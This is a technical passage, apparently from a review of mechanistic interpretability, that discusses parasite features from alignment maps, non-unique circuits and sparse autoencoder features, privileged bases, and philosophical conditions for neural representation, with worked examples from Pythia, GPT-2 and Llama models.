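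More seriously, a linear map can also make a network appear to implement an algorithm it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. Nothing in the model uses the neuron, so the model behaves as before. They show that researchers using a linear map could still wrongly conclude that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

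Suppose, for example, that we describe a layer with two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on anything. The second, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now take the linear map

u = g + n and v = 3g + n

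In the new coordinates "the man" is (−2, −4) and "the woman" is (0, 2). If we copy u from "the woman" to "the man", we get (0, −4). Mapping this back gives g = −2 and n = 2, so the model now predicts a plural verb, even though both subjects are singular. Under this map, the difference in gender between the subjects moved the activations along the direction that controls the verb.

The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A rotation can also produce one, under stricter conditions. In the example above, no rotation can raise n past 0, the border between singular and plural. But if g were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, a rotation of 45 degrees would be enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear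 maps that never lengthen a vector. The same restriction on alignment maps would exclude the map in the example, which turns (1, −1) into the longer vector (0, 2), but would still permit rotations.

Real models have parasite features too. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on Pythia-1b that made the verb depend on the subject's gender, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No researcher would propose this as the model's real algorithm, so the mistake is easy to spot. It is harder to spot in their other case, which involves addition. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a one from 7 + 4 into the tens column. Researchers had suggested that language models also keep a record of whether to carry. If so, copying this record from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into a run on 27 + 64 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

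Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model does such sums with over 99 per cent accuracy. A rotation followed by an unconstrained linear transformation of just two coordinates worked well. But moving activations within those two dimensions showed that one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. The model's ordinary activations all lay in a region where neither change occurred. For real agreement between subjects and verbs, by contrast, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

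The researchers also deleted the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them for addition. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Natural mappings

Another proposal is to exclude contrived mappings because they are unnatural. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discussed this kind of restriction in 2009, and it recalls Lewis's distinction between natural and arbitrary properties. Geiger and colleagues object that the restriction needs a justification from outside the interventionist account of explanation. Even with a very contrived mapping, we can work out how to intervene on the network to get each result the algorithm predicts, and on the interventionist account this kind of control is most of what we want from an explanation.

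However, control is weak evidence about how a network works. If we can set a layer's activations freely, we can make the network give any answer, which is the third condition of the theorem. In the proof, we have to know the algorithm's answer before we can choose the activations. The second equality circuit has the same problem on a smaller scale, because we change its answer by writing in a new one.

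We can make naturalness more precise by measuring the length of the map, much as *Really Real Patterns* suggests for the program that translates a physical system into a pattern. With a thousand inputs, the table in the proof may need an entry for each of 999,000 pairs of different inputs. A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons takes 120 numbers to specify, however many inputs there are. If a short map makes the algorithm's predictions correct in a huge number of cases, most of that success must be due to the network rather than the map.

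This doesn't set a maximum length for an acceptable map. A comparison with random networks helps, because a map that does equally well on random weights gives us no reason to think that training produced the algorithm. The eight-layer maps for the Pythia models fail this test. The linear map does much better, since its score rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they say they can't justify that formally. They also found that the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

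### What the states represent

Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Some philosophers take this to mean that a system carries out an algorithm only if its states already represent the right things. On this view, we would first decide what a network's states represent, then reject any mapping that conflicts with that.

Geiger and colleagues count a state as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state can be wrong. In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ carry information about whether two faces have the same expression, and the output depends on it. If we set these units to unequal values when the faces match, the units misrepresent the faces and the answer may be wrong.

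The condition about use rules out the random Pythia models, which don't do the task. It helps less in choosing between algorithms for a network that does the task, because we used the algorithm to identify h₃ and h₄ as a representation of matching faces. If a state's content comes from the algorithm, we can't use that content to decide whether the network implements the algorithm. The proposal needs some other source of content, and it is hard to say what that would be for states between input and output.

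The condition about error raises a further difficulty. Suppose a trained network matches the equality algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents them. But we could write a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception and so fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network has made no mistake. To call the case an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

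The system itself can give grounds for preferring the simpler algorithm. If training or feedback tends to correct the wrong answer, the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that simpler algorithms may be better guides to what a network will do next.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

This is the basis of their own answer to the triviality problem. They accept that, with no limit on translations, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers have usually seen only a small sample of that behaviour and want to know what the network will do with other inputs or after more training. An algorithm explains the behaviour well if it helps them predict this.

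For example, a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces might be using the algorithm with two comparisons. If so, and the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows just by feeding the arrows into the second comparison. If the child fails, we would conclude that the variable we called "sameness" covered only faces, or that we had the wrong algorithm.

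Contrived maps tend to fail this kind of test. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map for the Juana and Kristi task on one set of names, and it scored low on another set because it had learned something about particular names, not how the model processes names in general. Their maps did work on new cases similar to the training cases, so the result depends heavily on which new inputs are used.

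Some evidence also suggests that good alignments help researchers predict a model's behavior. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang et al. (2025), using only linear maps, could better predict models' performance on variants of a task after locating the variables involved. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two others. A variant might give the prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, which doesn't affect the comparison. Models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

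Geiger and colleagues think good explanations depend on the goals and limitations of the people who use them. But these goals and limitations don't affect whether a map fitted to some names also works for others, and even a reasoner without limitations would get the same result as Sutter and colleagues.

However, successful prediction doesn't always show that a network follows the steps of an algorithm. The algorithm that makes verbs agree with gender fails because it wrongly predicts that Pythia-1b will ordinarily write "the woman are". But carrying the one gives the right answer to every sum, so it will predict the answers of any model that adds well, however the model computes them. The case against the carry feature in Llama-3.1-8B comes from examining the model's internals, particularly the finding that it adds almost as well without the feature.

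## Whether the methods pick out one decomposition or many

Even if researchers agree on which alignment maps to allow, several explanations of a network may pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could have come from only one value of it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't tell what they are. If we also know that their product is 21, they must be 3 and 7, but we still can't tell which comes first, so the evidence identifies them only up to their order.

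We can apply identifiability to explanations once we have fixed what we want to explain, the criteria an explanation must meet, and which differences between explanations don't count. An explanation is identifiable if all the explanations that meet the criteria differ only in ways that don't count. For example, two SAEs with the same features in a different order give the same explanation.

An explanation of a network may not be identifiable because the network contains several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. This is a real plurality, and a full description would include all of them. In other cases the network has only one mechanism, but the available evidence is too limited to rule out alternatives. Two explanations that look different can also be the same explanation in different notation, like a distance given in miles and in kilometres.

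### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Their first search began with circuits. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit, checked whether the remainder still gave the right answers, and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, which made 45,543 explanations in all.

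The other search began with two algorithms for computing XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for their intermediate steps inside the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of matching their steps to the network's activations.

A smaller network shows how one circuit can have two sets of labels. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it computes

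p = x₁ + x₂

q = 2 − x₁ − x₂

y = p − ReLU(p − q)

So p is the number of ones, q is the number of zeros, and y is the smaller of the two.

| Inputs | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row. In one, p means "at least one input is 1" and q means "at least one input is 0", so y is 1 when both hold. In the other, p means "both inputs are 1" and q means "both inputs are 0", so y is 1 when neither holds.

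An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. If we copy p from a run in which both inputs are 1 into a run in which one input is 1 and the other is 0, then p is 2, q is 1 and y is 1. The first reading predicts this value of y, but the second predicts 0. The ambiguity therefore came partly from weak evidence. It also came from allowing only yes-or-no labels, since "p is the number of ones" covers both readings.

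Even with stronger evidence, Méloux and colleagues usually found more than one explanation for a network. They repeated both searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that used interchange interventions. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the activations. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

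These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by an idle connection or a single neuron. The test for circuits also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that also requires researchers to account for the parts they leave out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because an entirely different explanation shouldn't be rejected just for having one more neuron.

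### Different circuits for the same copying task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a text, which an induction circuit can do. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target.

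They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture weighted by word frequency. For each model and each kind of text, they ran the ACDC search algorithm three times, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs, and removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted text barely changes the model's output.

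The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared about 39 per cent of their combined connections, and two for different bands shared about 37 per cent. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. This might suggest that a model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

If so, the connections that ACDC found for only one band should help mainly with that band. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core of connections found for all five kinds of text. The band-specific connections achieved nothing without the core. Adding them to it in the largest model raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding random connections instead raised accuracy by only about one point.

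They also ran interchange interventions between texts from different bands. In every model except the smallest, at least 94 per cent of these interventions changed the output to the word implied by the copied state, and the rate was almost the same when both texts came from the same band.

The circuits differed in their parts but apparently not in their function. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the transformers where ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The copying test could still have missed differences in accuracy of one or two percentage points, and it didn't examine features inside a component.

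Redundancy would explain why the search finds different circuits. Suppose connections A and B carry the same signal and either is enough. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it removes B and has to keep A. Each resulting circuit is sufficient, but the network contains both connections, so a full description would list them as alternatives. The redundancy is a fact about the network, but which connection appears in the circuit diagram depends on the order in which the method tests them.

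The searches did overlap. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds of text alone recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. In the largest model, all 25 attention heads that behaved like the second step of an induction circuit were in the core found for every kind of text. The evidence is therefore stronger for the copying mechanism than for any particular list of connections.

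### Why a larger dictionary combines features

SAEs raise the same problem for features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on one layer of GPT-2.

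Researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary was complete by adding entries from a larger dictionary. In one dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 entries, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such entries generally improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so its dictionary had missed information. Other entries overlapped with entries already in the smaller dictionary, and adding them made the reconstructions worse unless the researchers first removed the entries they overlapped with.

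Some of the overlap is due to feature splitting. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text in a larger dictionary. The broad and narrow entries need not conflict, just as an animal can be both an echidna and a mammal. But Leask and colleagues also found entries in larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several entries from smaller ones.

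They illustrate the cause with coloured shapes. Suppose a layer has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If b is the direction for blue and s the one for square, the activations for a blue square are b + s. A dictionary with an entry for each colour and each shape has six entries, and rebuilds the blue square as

1·b + 1·s, with a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2

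A dictionary with an entry for each combination has nine. Its entry for blue squares is (b + s)/√2, which also has length 1, and it rebuilds the same activations as

√2 · (b + s)/√2, with a total strength of √2, or about 1.41

Both reconstructions are exact, so their losses differ only in the penalty on total strength. That penalty is 2λ with the six entries and 1.41λ with the nine, so an SAE with enough entries gets a lower loss by using the combinations. TopK SAEs, which limit how many entries can be active at once, also do better with the combinations, because each input then needs only one active entry.

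The penalty favours the nine combinations however the network uses the layer. Suppose two networks have the same activations here, but the later layers of one respond to colour and shape separately, while those of the other respond only to particular combinations, such as blue squares. An SAE trained on this layer would learn the same nine combinations every time for both networks, which would be misleading about the first.

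A different measure of simplicity can reverse the preference. A full description would also count the length of the dictionary, and a dictionary of six directions is shorter than one of nine. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two dictionaries would have 20 and 100 directions.

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in 2024, has the same cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with one entry for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The SAE can include the direction for L in the "lion" entry and leave the general entry off when that word appears. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, this again reduces the total strength from 2 to 1.41. The general entry then seems to detect words starting with L except, oddly, "lion".

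Leask and colleagues looked for combined entries in the dictionary of a GPT-2 SAE by training a second SAE on the dictionary's directions. The second SAE used 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 directions, with about four entries for each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given such a list and five candidate entries, GPT-4o-mini chose the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

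This shows that many entries have parts that people can recognise, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The second SAE explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. It also has a limited dictionary and is trained to keep few entries active, so the parts it finds depend on those settings too. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and call the choice of dictionary size subjective.

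### Changing only the random seed

SAEs with different dictionary sizes might differ only in their level of detail. Paulo and Belrose controlled for this by training SAEs of the same size on the same activations, in the same order, and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values.

They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in another so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall. They did this once with the directions that detect a feature and once with those that rebuild it. Two entries counted as shared if they were paired both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Even with this generous threshold, two SAEs for a layer of Pythia-160m shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with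 dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, shared 30 per cent.

Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer only slightly reduced the share of entries found in just one dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well.

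According to Paulo and Belrose, the differences arise because training improves an SAE in small steps until no small change helps, and different starting values can lead to different stopping points. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement may reflect unfinished training, but larger dictionaries reduced the overlap. SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small SAEs of that type had found over 90 per cent overlap. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on the type of SAE.

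Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which entries fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most entries reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

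When the researchers switched off some of the stable entries, those that had reappeared, the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions became much worse than when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable entries were active less often. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries from different runs lie in much the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Similarly, we can describe any point on a sheet of paper using axes parallel to its edges or axes along its diagonals. They think much of the instability reflects different choices of axes for the same space.

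Changing the axes is somewhat more than a change of notation, though, because it changes which entries are active on a given text, and so the labels that researchers give them. By the researchers' measure, the shared region also takes up about 60 per cent of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable entries, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies in that region.

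### When a decomposition must be unique

Mathematicians have proved that some dictionary learning problems have only one solution. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) connect SAEs with this older work in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths for each input, apart from the order and signs of the entries.

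Agreement about the dictionary isn't enough. Take a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and suppose two may be active at once. We can write the vector (2, 1) as

2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)

or as

1·(1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries unavoidably allow more than one decomposition, so two sparse autoencoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still disagree about which features are active.

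A condition called the restricted isometry property rules this out. Let z be the list of strengths and D the dictionary, so that Dz is the rebuilt vector. The condition is that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with few enough active entries, where δ is a number below 1. Roughly, this means that any small group of directions is close to perpendicular. Now suppose two lists z and z′ rebuild the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0. If the condition covers z − z′, the left-hand inequality gives ‖z − z′‖² = 0, so the two lists are the same. In the example, z − z′ is (1, 1, −√2). Its squared length is 4, but D turns it into zero, so the condition fails.

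A large dictionary has too many groups of directions to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues apply the condition only to groups that come from pairs of lists the SAE produces. They prove that this is enough to make the strengths nearly unique for the data in question. Researchers can measure this narrower condition on a trained SAE.

The data must be varied enough to fix the dictionary as well. Suppose the colours and shapes in the earlier example can each be strong or weak. The activations for blue squares then spread over a flat sheet containing the directions b and s, and those for blue circles over another. The two sheets meet only along b, which singles out the direction for blue. If everything blue were square, there would be no second sheet to separate blue from square. Nelson and colleagues similarly require that no two entries are always active together.

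Varied data can also favour the six separate entries in an SAE. For a strongly blue square with activations 2b + s, the separate entries are exact, with a total strength of 3. The combined entry fits best at a strength of about 2.12, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.30 for the separate entries and 0.71 for the combined one. If λ is 1, the losses are 3 and 2.62, so a strong enough penalty favours the combined entry even though the activations contain evidence for separate colours and shapes.

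Under different assumptions, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the true features. It assumes that almost every input contains only one feature and that no two features' directions point partly the same way. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier toy example meet the second condition. The first seems unrealistic for language models, since Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 used about 40 entries per token on average. However, an SAE's entries needn't match the true features one to one.

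*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases where the number of features is unknown. If each input contains only a few features and their directions are nearly perpendicular, its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. With colours and shapes of varying strength, that set is the six separate directions, even when λ is high enough that a combination would give an SAE a lower loss.

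### Are the assumptions facts about networks?

Causal representation learning studies a more general form of the same problem. Hidden variables c produce observations x = g(c), and the goal is to determine when we can recover c without knowing the function g. The observations aren't enough without further assumptions, because for any reversible function A that mixes the variables, A(c) produces the same observations through the function that undoes A and then applies g.

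One way to rule out the mixtures is to compare pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, as Joshi and colleagues do. Their method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, if the pairs are diverse enough. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them.

Researchers choose which texts to use, but this choice, like the choice of question, doesn't determine the result. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet will notice the difference. Likewise, whether sentiment and topic can vary separately in a model's activations is a fact about the model, which the right texts can reveal.

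The assumptions about sparsity are harder to classify. If the network has definite features, then whether only a few are active at once is a fact about the network, but researchers can't check it without first identifying the features. They can check only whether the entries of a trained SAE are sparse, which training guarantees. Nelson and colleagues' condition has a similar weakness as evidence about the network, because it concerns a learned dictionary. The analyst chooses λ and the number of entries.

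Analysts can also make results more stable without learning more about the network. Nelson and colleagues got more consistent results and smaller errors by changing the SAE's design and training. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from entries that had reappeared across many runs, and these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Both improvements are useful, but consistency alone is not evidence that a method has found the right units, since a method that always returned the individual neurons would also be perfectly consistent. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for finding true features.

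*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across seeds and conditions. If individual features change from run to run but the space they occupy doesn't, the stable explanation may be at the level of the space. This advice suits the Pythia circuits, where the copying mechanism was much more stable than the connections. But a more stable description doesn't necessarily explain more, since "the model copies a word" is even more stable and explains very little about how the model does it.

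How much researchers need to identify also depends on what they are claiming. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper described a circuit as "the" circuit for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers who want only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

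Uniqueness theorems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) concern how activations vary, which may not match how the network uses them. Suppose two networks have the same activations at the layer an SAE is trained on, but the later layers of one use colour and shape separately, while those of the other respond only to particular combinations. With enough variety in the data and a low enough sparsity penalty, an SAE could recover separate directions for colours and shapes in both networks. Researchers have to examine the later layers to tell the two apart.

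## Abstractions fixed by how the network itself reads its activations

On one view, a unit is privileged when later parts of the network use it. Two networks with the same activations at one layer may then have different privileged units, because their later layers respond to different aspects of those activations. This makes the units relative to the weights of the later layers but not to an observer, since those layers would respond in the same way if nobody ever studied the network.

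### Coordinates that the architecture fixes

We can describe the same activations using different axes. Researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis if something about the network makes one set of axes special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why we wouldn't expect the residual stream to have one. Every component reads from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix. Let h be the vector, W the matrix and R a rotation. If we replace h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹, the component receives

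(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

which is what it received before. If we also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, all the activations in the stream rotate but the model's answers stay the same. The stream's coordinates are therefore a convention.

Normalisation complicates this because the usual method, LayerNorm, depends on the axes. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and then rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor. A variant of RMSNorm instead divides the vector by a measure of its length and applies one factor to all coordinates, so it works the same way whichever perpendicular axes are used. Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer with this variant, and it performed as well as one with LayerNorm. When they rotated the trained model as just described, its loss barely changed.

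Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, so it matters whether we rotate the activations before or after applying it. For example, suppose the activations are (1, −1) and we rotate by 45 degrees. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. We therefore can't move the rotation past the ReLU and cancel it in the next matrix, which makes the neurons of an MLP a privileged basis. We can still reorder them, or double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it, without changing what the network computes.

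A privileged neuron need not represent a single concept, as the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 show. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes conflicting results on whether individual neurons match individual concepts, but also an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to align them.

### Coordinates that training singles out

The residual stream has special coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 200 million weights, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes reached extreme values. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would contribute only about 1/√1280 of its size, or 3 per cent, to any one coordinate.

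The researchers checked this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Arbitrary directions should give a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Next, the researchers trained a transformer with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. It learned equally well, but the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream and appeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used for their computations. The researchers suspected that Adam, the standard training algorithm, caused the extreme coordinates because it scales the update to each weight separately, but they hadn't proved it.

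Training can single out coordinates that the architecture treats like any others. No observer chooses them, and they might help explain how training shaped the model. But the model can do the same computation in rotated coordinates, so their special status doesn't help explain its answers.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general test. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, any quantity that differs between them is a property of the weights, not of the function. An attention head scores each key vector against a query vector by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives scores of 2 and 1. Another setting of the weights could give the query (2, −1) and the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). The scores are still 2 and 1, but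 the angle between the keys is now 45 degrees instead of 90.

An explanation that relies on the angle between keys therefore relies on something that doesn't affect the head's output. Yao and colleagues accept that such an angle is still a fact about the particular trained network. To claim anything more general, researchers would have to show that the angle stays the same across training runs.

### Information, use and error

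These symmetries rule out some units but don't tell us what the remaining ones represent. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to do its task.
- The activations can misrepresent the property.

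Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Geiger and colleagues' account of representation has the same three. Harding works out how to test them in language models. For information, she uses a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

information about Z in h ≥ H(Z) − the probe's average loss

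where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. If Z has two equally likely values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits on new inputs shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In the earlier example, a language model has an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. A probe on that neuron could have a loss close to zero even though the model doesn't use the information.

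To test whether a network uses information in its activations, Harding proposes removing that information while leaving everything else in the activations unchanged, then checking whether the network does its task worse. Removing only that information is hard. To get the verb right in "The man with the children waves at us", a model must represent that "man" is singular and that "man", not "children", is the subject. Removing the first piece of information may damage the second.

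Misrepresentation explains some failures. For example, a model may wrongly reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still be good enough for a model to succeed at a particular task.

Harding relates her conditions to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of content. For Shea, a state represents a property if it correlates with the property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. As in Wright's definition of function, history determines the function, so no observer has to assign it. Shea's account could also let researchers assign content to states between input and output without first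 choosing an algorithm for the network.

Researchers still have to decide which property a state represents and which task the network performs. A state that correlates with plural subjects may also correlate with subjects that end in "s", and only words such as "children" can distinguish the two. The task can also be hard to identify, because language models are trained in several stages with different objectives. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, so in her framework what a state represents is relative to a task. The answer therefore depends on the question asked, but it is observer-relative only if it still varies between observers who have agreed on the task.

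### Are directions the network's own units?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the units networks use are directions. Yao and colleagues argue that it is several hypotheses. One is that adding the same vector to the activations always changes a concept in the same way. Another is that a weighted sum of the activations reveals the concept. A third is that the activations are a sum of feature directions.

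The direction that introduces a concept into a network's activations can differ from the direction a later unit uses to detect it. Suppose adding v = (1, 1) to the activations introduces a concept, and a later unit detects it with the weights w = (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first weight to compensate, v becomes (2, 1) and w becomes (0.5, 1). The unit's response to the concept is still 2, but the two directions no longer match. A probe finds a direction for detecting a concept, so researchers need further evidence before treating it as the direction that changes the concept or the one that later layers read.

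Some features also need more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on models that represent days of the week and months in a circle, where no single direction is enough for the computation. A circle suits the task because two days after Saturday is Monday, whereas on a line the two would be far apart. The hypothesis can accommodate this if it allows a feature to be a plane. It is harder to reconcile with the curves described in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), along which the best direction for a probe keeps changing. The "onion" representations in small recurrent networks are a clearer exception. They store a symbol's position in the size of its vector, and no direction or plane belongs to a single position.

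A curve in the activations may still be irrelevant to a particular computation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. Its activations for different numbers lie on a curve, but the researchers could often change which number it chose by replacing only the part of the activations along one direction with its value from another run.

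They traced the computation through the following steps:

1. An attention head copies information about the first number, y₁, to the position of the second, y₂.
2. The residual stream adds the two together as v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂). Here v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a strength.
3. Some MLP neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. Neurons in the next layer combine these results into an overall comparison.
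5. A single direction in the residual stream then records which number is larger.

The model records the position of the larger number, not its value. In one type of test, the researchers copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, because the copied activations indicated that the first number was larger.

This is good evidence that the model uses directions for this task. The researchers found v₂ by taking the direction along which the activations varied most, without fitting it to the model's answers. But they found v₁ with distributed alignment search, which on its own would make a parasite feature harder to rule out. The units also change during the computation, from directions in the residual stream to neurons in the MLPs, as we would expect if only the MLPs have a basis fixed by the architecture.

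The result covers two-digit numbers with different first digits, and the researchers found a similar mechanism for comparing three numbers. They suggest that addition may depend on the curve, and cite a model that uses a curved representation of how many characters it has written to decide where to break a line. One set of activations can therefore contain several structures that the network uses for different tasks.

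### Representations a model can put into words

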